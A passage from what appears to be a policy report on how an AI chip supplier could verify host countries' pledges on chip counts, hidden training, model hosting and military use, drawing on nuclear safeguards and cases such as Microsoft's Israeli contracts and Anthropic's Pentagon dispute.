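| Hardware attestation | A signed report from the chip | Which approved software is running | On sale, but not ready for whole training clusters |
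| Limits on links | Connections between groups of chips | That chips cannot easily combine | Possible outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Inspectors and staff | Premises, records, people | Almost any violation, with luck | Usable now |

### Counting and locating chips

The supplier in a compute deal starts with export records that show how many chips it delivered. To be sure of a year's warning, it would have to notice the loss of 1,600 chips. That is 1.6 percent of the cluster in the example, but only 0.3 percent of the 500,000 chips that the Emirates planned to import each year.

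The accounts would have to become more precise over time. If negotiators lowered the limit sixfold after a year to match the efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues estimate, the number of chips that mattered would fall from 1,600 to about 260. A large data centre replaces more chips than that each year because of ordinary breakdowns. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year, equivalent to 450 in a cluster of 100,000. Inspectors would then have to track every broken chip until someone destroyed it or sent it back.

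Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, remote video as moderately effective, and checks of shipping documents as weak because the documents can be forged. Inspectors on site compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with export records, but they cannot rely on labels alone. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included showing inspectors replica servers that did not work. Inspectors can do a stronger check by switching a chip on and verifying its identity with a cryptographic key built into it.

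The supplier could also pick serial numbers at random and give the host 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If 5,000 of the 100,000 chips had left the country, 59 requests would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. However, this test checks only location, because a chip doing forbidden work in its declared building could still be returned on time.

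Chips can also report their location remotely. A trusted server sends a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip less than 100 kilometres away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a host can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow reply does not show that it is far away.

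Avellar and Grunewald estimate that this system would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, far less than the chips cost. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The system works only once the chips are installed and connected, so it would not reveal a theft during shipping until the chips failed to come online.

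### Looking for undeclared data centres

If a host diverted 5,000 chips, they would draw 7 megawatts before cooling, at 1,400 watts each, which is close to the limit of what satellites can find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can usually detect a site of 10 megawatts or more, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, if nobody has tried to hide it. A site that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

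The cooling equipment of a one-megawatt data centre resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. Electricity records are ambiguous too, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large and steady load all day. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a site small enough to escape notice will become more capable over time.

Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they expect one at the upper end to be difficult to hide. They note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they estimate that around a million might remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

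Good chip accounts are more valuable than good satellites for checking this pledge. A country that gets nearly all its advanced chips from one supplier cannot fill a secret data centre without leaving a gap in the accounts, unless it buys smuggled chips or chips from another country. Covert enrichment is harder for nuclear inspectors to detect, because a country can mine its own uranium and build its own centrifuges.

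### Telling training from inference

Even if all the chips are where they should be, a verifier still has to check what they are doing. Both inference and training run input through the model, but training also works backwards to find how each weight should change and then updates the weights. These extra steps affect how much power a chip draws and how it uses memory. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether an outsider could tell training from inference.

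Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, sampled once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and flagged 3.06 percent of other work as training. They then disguised training using 20 families of methods and tested the classifier on disguises it had not seen. Its accuracy averaged 95.2 percent, but was only 43 to 87 percent when the people designing the disguise had studied how the classifier worked.

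Those results assume that the operator reports the readings accurately. The operator controls the reporting software, so a government that wanted to cheat could falsify the readings unless the chip's maker added protections that do not yet exist. Inspectors can avoid that problem by attaching their own sensor to the power cable.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped such a sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. They also made 680 recordings of disguised training. The classifier caught three of the four disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had not seen them before. It caught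 the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule for detecting when the weights change.

The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which would stretch the four-month run to between five and twelve months if the same slowdown applied at that scale. A detector that a host can evade may therefore still be worth installing, because evading it slows the run and gives the supplier more time to learn of the run in some other way.

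*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach on one H200. Its detector learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of training or disguises. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden in ordinary inference, usually within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

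This approach depends on a recording that covers all the permitted work and contains no training. If inspectors omit a permitted service, the alarm goes off almost constantly whenever that service runs, so they will notice the mistake. But if the recording contains some training, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign that it is failing. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and repeat it whenever the operator introduced a new kind of work. Kimpson tested one small model and a few types of permitted activity, whereas a commercial data centre may serve hundreds of customers who change their software every week.

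At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 100,000 chips would also produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could not investigate each one, but they could monitor the total. If the cluster were running only inference and the telemetry classifier performed as it did in the tests, it would flag about 3,060 chips by mistake. If 5,000 of the chips were instead training undisguised, the classifier would flag about 7,850 in total, and still about 5,050 if it recognised only 43 percent of those 5,000. Either increase would stand out, provided inspectors knew the normal error rate accurately and it did not change much as customers came and went.

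However, most hosts would also do some permitted training. If a tenth of the cluster were fine-tuning models for local companies, the detectors would correctly flag 10,000 chips as training, and inspectors would have to match each one to a declared job. The detectors identify training on a chip, but they do not measure how many operations have gone into a particular model, which is what the pledge limits. They may also miss much of reinforcement learning, where most of the computation can be inference.

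### Measuring how much work a cluster did

Inspectors might try to estimate the number of operations from electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on Nvidia A100 chips and found that power use gives only a rough estimate. Even when the inspector knew which number format a declared job used, the energy used per operation varied about twofold with the data. An inspector has to allow for that whole range, which leaves room for undeclared work.

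In one test, a chip did hidden work equal to 41 percent of its capacity while its total energy use stayed within what a job with no hidden work might have needed. The theoretical maximum was 116 percent, which exceeds 100 because hidden work can use a faster number format than the one that defines the chip's capacity. The maximum fell to 5.9 percent under assumptions very favourable to the inspector, who could rerun the declared work, knew the chip's clock speed, and could assume that any hidden work resembled ordinary language-model computation. Nobody yet has a practical way to observe the clock speed independently.

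The hidden run in the example uses 5 percent of the chips at 40 percent utilisation, or 2 percent of the cluster's peak capacity, which would fit within even the smallest of these margins. Kimpson and colleagues studied single chips and have not worked out how the uncertainty would add up across a whole data centre. On present evidence, though, an electricity meter alone could not rule out such a run.

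The alternative is for an operator to account for everything its chips did, to prove that it has not exceeded a training limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this "compute accounting". If the declared jobs use all of the site's capacity and none contributes to a forbidden model, no capacity is left for a hidden run.

Legitimate jobs never use all of the chips' capacity, so an inspector has to judge how much unused capacity is normal. Suppose 100,000 chips normally run at 40 percent utilisation. If 5,000 of them were training secretly, the operator could attribute the declared work to all 100,000, and average utilisation would appear to be 38 percent. To notice the difference, engineers would need to predict the efficiency of every job very accurately, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

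### Recomputing samples of logged work

Inspectors can test an operator's logs by repeating some of the work. The operator supplies the model, the inputs and the software settings for a job, and a separate computer that both sides trust reruns part of the job. If the results match, the job probably ran as the operator described. Repeating 1 percent of the work of a 100,000-chip cluster would take about 1,000 chips of the same kind.

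Matching is hard because chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these small differences can build up over a long training run and produce a model with different weights, even if nobody has cheated. An inspector who accepts approximate matches could miss some undeclared work.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) largely removed this uncertainty for inference. Repeated runs gave the same result down to the last bit when the software, the type of chip and the number of requests processed together were the same, except in a few software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted the exact results from four types of Nvidia chip, so an inspector would not need to own the same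 hardware. The operator would only need to record a little more information with each batch of requests.

Recomputing is useful for checking a pledge about hosting, since inspectors could check that a data centre's answers came from the model it had declared. It is less useful for a pledge about training, because nobody has yet shown the same precision for a large training run. It also tests only the jobs that appear in the logs, so it has to be combined with a way to show that the logs are complete.

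*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that would hash and timestamp all data entering and leaving a data centre, making the logs much harder to alter. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs accounted for that traffic. This record would be the closest equivalent to uranium dust because it would remain after the job had ended. It would not cover data centres the host had never declared.

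Any of these checks would require the host to reveal a great deal. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that the trusted computer could report only whether a job matched, not its contents. They warn that this would be hard to secure in practice, and that governments may come to consider the information as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. The host might also reasonably worry about commercial spying.

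### Attestation and limits on links

The key server that protects a sealed model relies on hardware attestation. A chip signs a report on the software it has loaded, using a secret key fixed inside it at manufacture. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that Nvidia's current reports cover the chip's built-in software and whether its confidential mode is on, but not its location. Further software could extend these reports to the model being run, so a supplier could confirm that a sealed American model in Abu Dhabi was running unaltered.

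Attestation is much better at proving that something happened than that something did not. Each chip's report covers only that chip. A deal could require every chip to report at regular intervals, so that the host would have to explain any missing report. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the technology was not yet ready for training runs across hundreds or thousands of chips.

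A tamper-resistant meter inside the chip would be more direct, because it would count the operations that the pledge limits. The H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the operator's software can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a secure version would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. A supplier signing a deal now would rely on chips without a secure meter.

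A supplier could limit the links between groups of chips instead of observing training. The draft rule of March 2026 would have done this for small installations, and another American proposal would have restricted communication outside an approved group to less than one gigabyte a second. No chip on sale enforces such a limit, but an operator could restrict the network cables and switches, and inspectors could check them. Such limits are becoming less useful because start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections.

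### Inspectors and staff

People can notice things that sensors miss. Four months of work on 5,000 chips would require engineers, data and a lot of storage, and somebody would have to explain to customers or managers why 5 percent of the cluster was unavailable. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, and a small, loyal team in a government building might keep its secret for years.

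The way Gulf deals allocate chips may make such a pledge easier to check. Where American companies run the data centres, their employees would probably notice if thousands of chips stopped serving customers. The supplier would know much less about a site that G42 or a ministry ran for itself.

It is also unclear who would carry out the inspections. BIS has a small staff and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million requested for it in 2027 would fully solve the problem. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do much of the work, but no accreditation system exists. No country has given an international agency the right to inspect data centres as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants.

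### Which pledge could a supplier check today?

A cap on the number of chips is by far the easiest pledge to check. The supplier knows how many it delivered, inspectors can count them on site, and location checks could soon cover the time between visits. A low cap also makes it less important to know what the chips are doing, because a host with 3,200 chips would need six months to reach 10^26 operations even if it deceived its inspectors completely. The main gap is that the host could get chips from elsewhere, which would not appear in the supplier's accounts.

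A pledge not to train frontier models is only partly checkable on a large cluster. A supplier could probably detect a crude violation now, such as a host taking most of the cluster away from its customers for a week. A careful host that used 5 percent of the chips and disguised the work would have a fair chance of going undetected. The best detectors have worked on single chips and small servers, power meters are too imprecise, and complete logs depend on equipment that nobody has installed. Baker and colleagues conclude that a determined government could probably get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

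Checking the pledge is easier if the supplier's companies run the site, because they can keep the logs themselves instead of relying on the host's account. It is also easier if the host pledges to do no training at all on a particular cluster. Inspectors could then treat any sign of training as a violation, without working out how many operations went into each model. Few hosts would want to give up fine-tuning, but they could move it to a smaller, separate cluster and accept closer monitoring there.

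A ban on hosting frontier weights is the hardest to check. If a data centre offers a forbidden model to the public, inspectors can ask it questions or recompute some of its answers. Private use is much harder to find. It might need only one rack of 72 chips, and inspectors would have to examine more than 4,000 of the cluster's 100,000 chips to have a 95 percent chance of checking at least one from that rack. A copy that nobody is running would not show up in the power readings or the chip accounts.

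## Peaceful-use assurances when one cluster serves civilian and military users

A host country could comply with every limit on training and hosting and still let its military use the cluster. Nuclear cooperation agreements address this risk through peaceful-use assurances. An AI equivalent would have to define military use, and the supplier would need a way to detect it on machines that also serve hospitals and banks.

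### What the nuclear promise covers

Under the statute, as Kerr and Nikitin summarise it, a partner guarantees that it will not use anything transferred "for any nuclear explosive device or for any other military purpose". The ban on other military purposes would rule out, for example, running a submarine's reactor on American-supplied uranium.

The checks on peaceful-use assurances in nuclear trade are narrower than the assurances themselves. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, inspectors have the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nobody has diverted material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. The criteria for individual American export licences also rule out nuclear explosives and research on them, but don't mention other military uses. The assurance against those other uses therefore rests mainly on bookkeeping between governments.

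Negotiators have also had to decide what counts as a military purpose. The US agreement with India allows military bases to draw power from a network fed by civil reactors, and military hospitals to use medical isotopes, without counting either as a military purpose. The rule on power is sensible because nobody can sort the electricity on a national grid by customer. An army with an ordinary account on a large AI service is somewhat similar. But electricity does much the same thing in a barracks as in a school, while an army could use a model for specifically military work, such as writing a list of targets.

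### How the promise follows uranium through the books

Uranium covered by a peaceful-use promise to a foreign government is called "obligated". GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains how American officials track it. A national database records the obligations on each stock and processes about a million transactions a year. The United States sends its partners annual reports, usually with national totals rather than figures for individual plants.

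The peaceful-use promise attaches to a quantity of uranium, not to particular atoms. Suppose one plant holds 100 tonnes that carry an Australian obligation, and another holds 100 tonnes of the same type with no obligation. They can exchange the obligations on 40 tonnes without moving any uranium. The first plant then has 60 obligated tonnes, and the second has 40. GAO counted 817 such exchanges between October 2003 and November 2015. Most let companies meet a customer's contract without the cost and risk of shipping uranium.

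A single batch of uranium may carry peaceful-use obligations to four partners at once if an Australian company mines it, a plant using Canadian technology converts it to gas, a European plant enriches it and a Japanese plant turns it into fuel.

These accounts constrain the American weapons programme. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, increases the power of US warheads but decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so the government has to keep making more. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, produces it in two reactors that also supply the public with electricity. Those reactors must use only unobligated uranium as fuel.

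A peaceful-use promise can evidently bind a government that badly wants the material for weapons. The United States lost its last source of newly enriched unobligated uranium, which is free of such promises, in 2013, when the Paducah plant in Kentucky stopped enriching. The main plant now working uses European technology, so its product carries a peaceful-use obligation. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) reports that existing unobligated stocks should last until the 2040s, and that officials estimate that three efforts to develop a long-term supply will cost about $140 billion through 2105. The restriction on using obligated uranium for weapons rests on policy as well as law, and GAO (2014) called for a review of it, but it still applies.

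The accounts are weaker as verification because the partners rely on what the United States tells them. GAO also found that some plants had carried negative balances for long periods, meaning they had exchanged obligations without holding enough of the material to cover the exchange. In some circumstances, this could put the United States in breach of its agreements.

### Obligation accounting for chips

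A compute deal could apply the peaceful-use promise to chip-hours. For example, if 60,000 of a cluster's 100,000 chips came with the promise, the host could use up to 350 million of the cluster's 876 million chip-hours a year for military work.

If the parties balanced the accounts only once a year, the host could give the entire cluster to its army for 146 days and still comply. Uranium accounts avoid this problem because unused uranium stays in storage, whereas an unused hour of computing is lost, so the parties would have to balance compute accounts every day or even every hour. Alternatively, they could copy the tritium rule and require each military job to run entirely on chips not covered by a peaceful-use promise.

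The larger difficulty is tracking what the chips produce. A Section 123 promise also covers material made with supplied goods, which can be tracked through accounting records, but this method doesn't work for copied files. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on obligated chips and the army takes a copy, the records will show no discrepancy.

### The exception for submarines

Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a country without nuclear weapons withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as naval propulsion. The country must tell the IAEA, promise not to make explosives with the material, and confirm that the use doesn't conflict with an earlier peaceful-use commitment. Safeguards resume when the material returns to civilian use.

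The IAEA learns the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, but it has no right to approve the military activity or see its classified details. Australia and Brazil have opened talks with the agency about such arrangements for planned submarines, but neither has a nuclear submarine in service yet.

A host could make a similar declaration about chips, for example that it is withdrawing 5,000 of its 100,000 for military use. Inspectors would know how many had left the civil account but not what the chips were used for, which a defence ministry might accept. But the supplier would be taking a considerable risk, because 5,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about four months. It would probably want a separate cap on withdrawn chips, or a right to check that nobody had linked them for training.

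### What would count as military on a cluster?

Negotiators could borrow the detailed definitions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, last updated in December 2024. These American export rules apply to seven countries, including China and Russia, so they would not bind a Gulf host as they stand.

A "military end use" means building something into an item on the US Munitions List or related control lists, or supporting the operation, maintenance, repair, development or production of such an item. A "military end user" is an armed service, the national guard, the national police, a government intelligence organisation, or anyone whose functions are intended to support military end uses.

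The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* cover a smaller group, the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces and national guard. The corresponding end use also involves listed military items, specifically ones that support these organisations.

Applied to four ordinary jobs, the definitions give uneven results.

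| Job | Judged by use | Judged by user |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an army's logistics | Military for tank parts, doubtful for food | Military |
| Translating for an army | Military for a missile repair manual, doubtful for intercepted calls | Military, and military intelligence if that branch of the army asks |
| Analysing satellite images | Military if it helps to operate a weapon, doubtful for a general map | Depends on the customer |
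| Defending hospital networks at a civilian cyber agency | Usually civilian | Civilian, unless the agency belongs to an intelligence service |

The definition of military end use fits AI poorly because its drafters were thinking of goods that go into weapons or keep them working. An army can use AI to translate thousands of intercepted calls without touching anything on a munitions list. A test based on the user covers that translation, but it also covers too much. A police force counts as a military end user even when it uses a model to look for a missing child. Read literally, the term also includes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre when it advises a hospital, because the Centre is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

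An older rule on general-purpose microprocessors is closer to the problem of AI chips. *Military End-Use Examples for Section 744.17* (2003), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists command and control, electronic warfare, and surveillance systems "suitable for supporting military operations". That covers the processing of intercepted calls and satellite images. But "suitable" refers to what a system could do, and a general-purpose model could do a great deal of military work that no one has used it for.

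The definitions may change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024) proposed revising them and adding a separate control on "military-support" end users, a control that is not in the December 2024 text.

For a compute deal, starting with the user would be more practical, since an operator can at least look up who holds an account. The parties could then exempt police work, military hospitals and the defence of civilian networks, and ban a short list of uses for everyone. They would still have to decide how to treat contractors, such as a haulage company that might use one model to plan deliveries of both groceries and tank parts.

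### When the supplier wants some military use

A blanket ban on military use would contradict American policy towards some hosts. The United States made the Emirates a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the Federal Register notice of July 2026 cites the country's role in the war against Iran. The United States has also eased missile and drone exports to the Emirates, so it has little reason to deny the Emirati military a translation model.

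It might still object to particular uses, such as mass surveillance of civilians or work for a third country's army. The promise would then allow the military customer but forbid some of its jobs, which is much harder to check than a complete ban. An operator can enforce a complete ban by closing every account that belongs to the armed forces, but to enforce a partial ban it has to know what an approved army is using the cluster for.

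Nuclear law separates civil from military cooperation. Kerr and Nikitin note that the Atomic Energy Act authorises exports of naval reactors and some weapons information outside the civil agreements. The United States could likewise sign one compute agreement for civil clusters and another for military ones, so that military sales would not weaken the peaceful-use assurance for the civil clusters. To do so, it would have to end the July 2026 rule's practice of supplying chips to civil and military customers under the same approval.

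### A hospital and a targeting cell look alike

A reactor's equipment can reveal a military purpose. To make tritium for nuclear weapons, the Tennessee Valley Authority loads special rods containing lithium, which an ordinary power reactor does not need. A computing cluster needs no special equipment for military work. A hospital summarising patient notes can run the same model as a military targeting cell summarising intercepted calls, with much the same electrical signals.

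Even the text of a request may not show whether its purpose is civilian or military. A road engineer and a tank battalion might both upload a photograph of a bridge and ask how much weight it can bear. Evidence of purpose therefore has to come from the people and organisations involved with the cluster, and any such evidence requires the host to disclose information.

| Evidence | What it can show | How a host could defeat it | What the host has to disclose |
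|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity checks | Who holds the account | Use a contractor or front company | Its customer list |
| Operator's usage logs | How much of each service a customer uses, and when | Spread the work over many accounts | How busy its army is, perhaps just before an attack |
| Content monitoring | The request and the answer | Split the job into harmless-looking pieces | Patient records, trade secrets and military plans |
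| Separate military site | Where declared military work happens | Run extra military work at the civil site | The location of the military site |

Identity checks reveal the least confidential information, and banks already accept similar ones. They are also easier when the supplier's companies run the site. IFP points out that an American cloud operator can verify its customers, record basic patterns of use and cut off access, whereas a supplier that ships chips outright can no longer see or control how they are used. Identity checks would catch a defence ministry using its own name, but they would be much less effective against one that buys analysis from a civilian company.

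Content monitoring is the only method in the table that examines the job itself, but it conflicts with confidential computing, a feature that suppliers want to sell. IFP recommends confidential computing to reassure governments worried about their sovereignty and data. If the chips hide a customer's requests from the operator, the operator can't check them for military use.

A possible compromise is an automatic filter inside the protected area that reports only when a request matches a forbidden category. The host would have to trust that the filter reported nothing else, and the supplier would have to trust it to recognise a targeting job split into many harmless-looking requests. The filter would be most useful against careless users, but it might at least make systematic military work slower and more awkward.

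Separate sites avoid much of this intrusion because the supplier can apply looser rules to the military site and stricter ones to the civil site. However, the host has to pay for duplicate buildings and staff, and for chips that sit idle. Separation simplifies the other checks but does not replace them, because the supplier must still check that no military work has moved to the civil site.

### How Israeli military use of Microsoft's cloud came to light

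The best-documented test of these methods is Microsoft's enforcement of its own terms of service. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's Azure cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

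On 6 August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit that use. Nine days later, the company announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling.

According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the Guardian's investigation identified the unit as Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence service, and found that the storage began in 2022. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that officers used the calls to prepare airstrikes. Leaked documents reportedly mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to the unit.

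On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers worked from financial statements, internal documents and emails, and never opened the customer's files. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments.

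This is useful evidence about usage logs. Microsoft could use its business records to confirm part of an allegation once someone had made it, but its own first review had missed the problem, and the company had a strong interest in the result. If the reported dates are right, the use went on for about three years. The IAEA's goal is to detect diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month.

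The case also weakens the argument that the supplier's own staff would notice and report misuse. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026, and The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that the company had investigated whether its local unit was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's work. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises closer oversight of security clearances in some foreign markets. A local engineer who holds the host government's clearance may be legally barred from telling an American manager what a military customer is doing.

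Microsoft's other remedies include stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts and a channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously, neither of which involves reading customers' data. These steps are sensible given how the use came to light, but a supplier could not rely on a leak in a country where whistleblowers face prison.

A contract can also weaken the supplier's response to a breach. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* describes protections that make it difficult for some companies to cancel agreements with the Israeli government and defence ministry unilaterally. A host in a compute deal could ask for similar protection because it reasonably wants a reliable service. A supplier that agreed might then discover a breach and have no quick way to stop it.

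### Anthropic and the US defence department

A dispute in the United States raised the earlier question of whether a military customer will accept any limit on use. Anthropic had a contract with the defence department from 2024 and renewed it in 2025. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, the contract had two main exceptions, which barred the department from using the company's technology for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

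Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on a court opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March he determined that using Anthropic's Claude models in the Pentagon's systems presented a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March officials ordered the models removed within 180 days.

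Courts have ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation before her was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement law, finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion about the security risk. Anthropic was weighing its options after that ruling (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

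Anthropic maintained that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave it no role in operational decisions. A peaceful-use assurance likewise rules out categories of use in advance. The department rejected even two narrow exceptions, yet it still accepts a complete ban on military use of obligated uranium. The uranium promises, however, are to foreign governments, and the department did not want a private company limiting its work. A host's armed forces might object to an American company's limits for the same reason, and accept them more readily in an agreement between governments.

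A promise of "lawful use" would be a poor substitute for a peaceful-use assurance in a compute deal, because the host country writes its own laws. It could pass a statute permitting a new kind of surveillance, and the promise would then prohibit less even though the agreement hadn't changed.

### Attacks on Gulf data centres

The Gulf states have another reason to care whether military work shares a building with civilian services. Data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates were among the first targets of Iranian drones and missiles in the 2026 war. Leber and colleagues report that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and that Iranian missiles hit Amazon sites in Bahrain again in July after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi in a video.

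It is less clear whether Iran attacked these sites as military targets. Leber and colleagues describe the strikes on the Gulf monarchies as pressure on the United States to agree to a ceasefire, which would be just as much a motive for striking a data centre that served only banks. The attacks therefore don't establish that any of the sites was used for military work.

Mixed use would weaken a site's legal protection from attack. Under the law of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs targeting software might qualify even if most of its customers are hospitals, although an attacker would have to weigh the harm to civilians. A credible peaceful-use assurance would help a host argue that its civil cluster was not a lawful target. It might not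 stop an enemy that wanted to cause economic damage, and moving military work to a separate site would show that enemy which site to attack.

### A civilian cluster can free other chips for the army

A host could honour a peaceful-use promise and still gain military computing power. Suppose it already owns 20,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips and uses 16,000 for civilian work and 4,000 for its army. It then receives 35,000 Blackwell Ultra chips for strictly civilian use. It moves its hospitals' and banks' computing to the new cluster, where an inspector would find no violation, and gives all 20,000 old chips to the army, which now has five times as many as before.

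The United States does something similar with uranium. GAO lists obligation exchanges among the ways to preserve unobligated stocks, which carry no peaceful-use commitments, for tritium production. Foreign uranium can then fuel ordinary power stations while the unobligated uranium supports the weapons programme. This is legal because the foreign uranium stays in peaceful use. Critics of the American nuclear deal with India, which Congress approved in 2008, objected on the same grounds that imported reactor fuel would leave India more of its own uranium for bombs.

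Nuclear agreements with most countries prevent this kind of substitution through a different condition. A partner without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so any uranium that imports free up stays under inspection and can't go into a bomb. An equivalent for AI would cover every advanced chip in the country, including those the host bought elsewhere. Few governments with armed forces would agree to that, and the United States would not want a defence partner to accept it.

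The supplier can at least estimate the effect before it signs. The host cannot free more chips than it was already using for civilian work, so a country buying its first cluster frees none. In the example, the 16,000 freed chips have about the same total processing performance as 4,200 Blackwell Ultras, or 12 percent of the new cluster. The supplier could reduce the effect by requiring the host to return or retire old chips as new ones arrive. This would work best for chips the supplier had provided itself and could count.

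Money and rented computing are harder to trace. A host that no longer has to buy civilian chips can spend the savings on military ones, if another supplier will sell them. A military customer that loses one cloud service can look for another. After Microsoft disabled the Israeli ministry's services, sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 had planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud.
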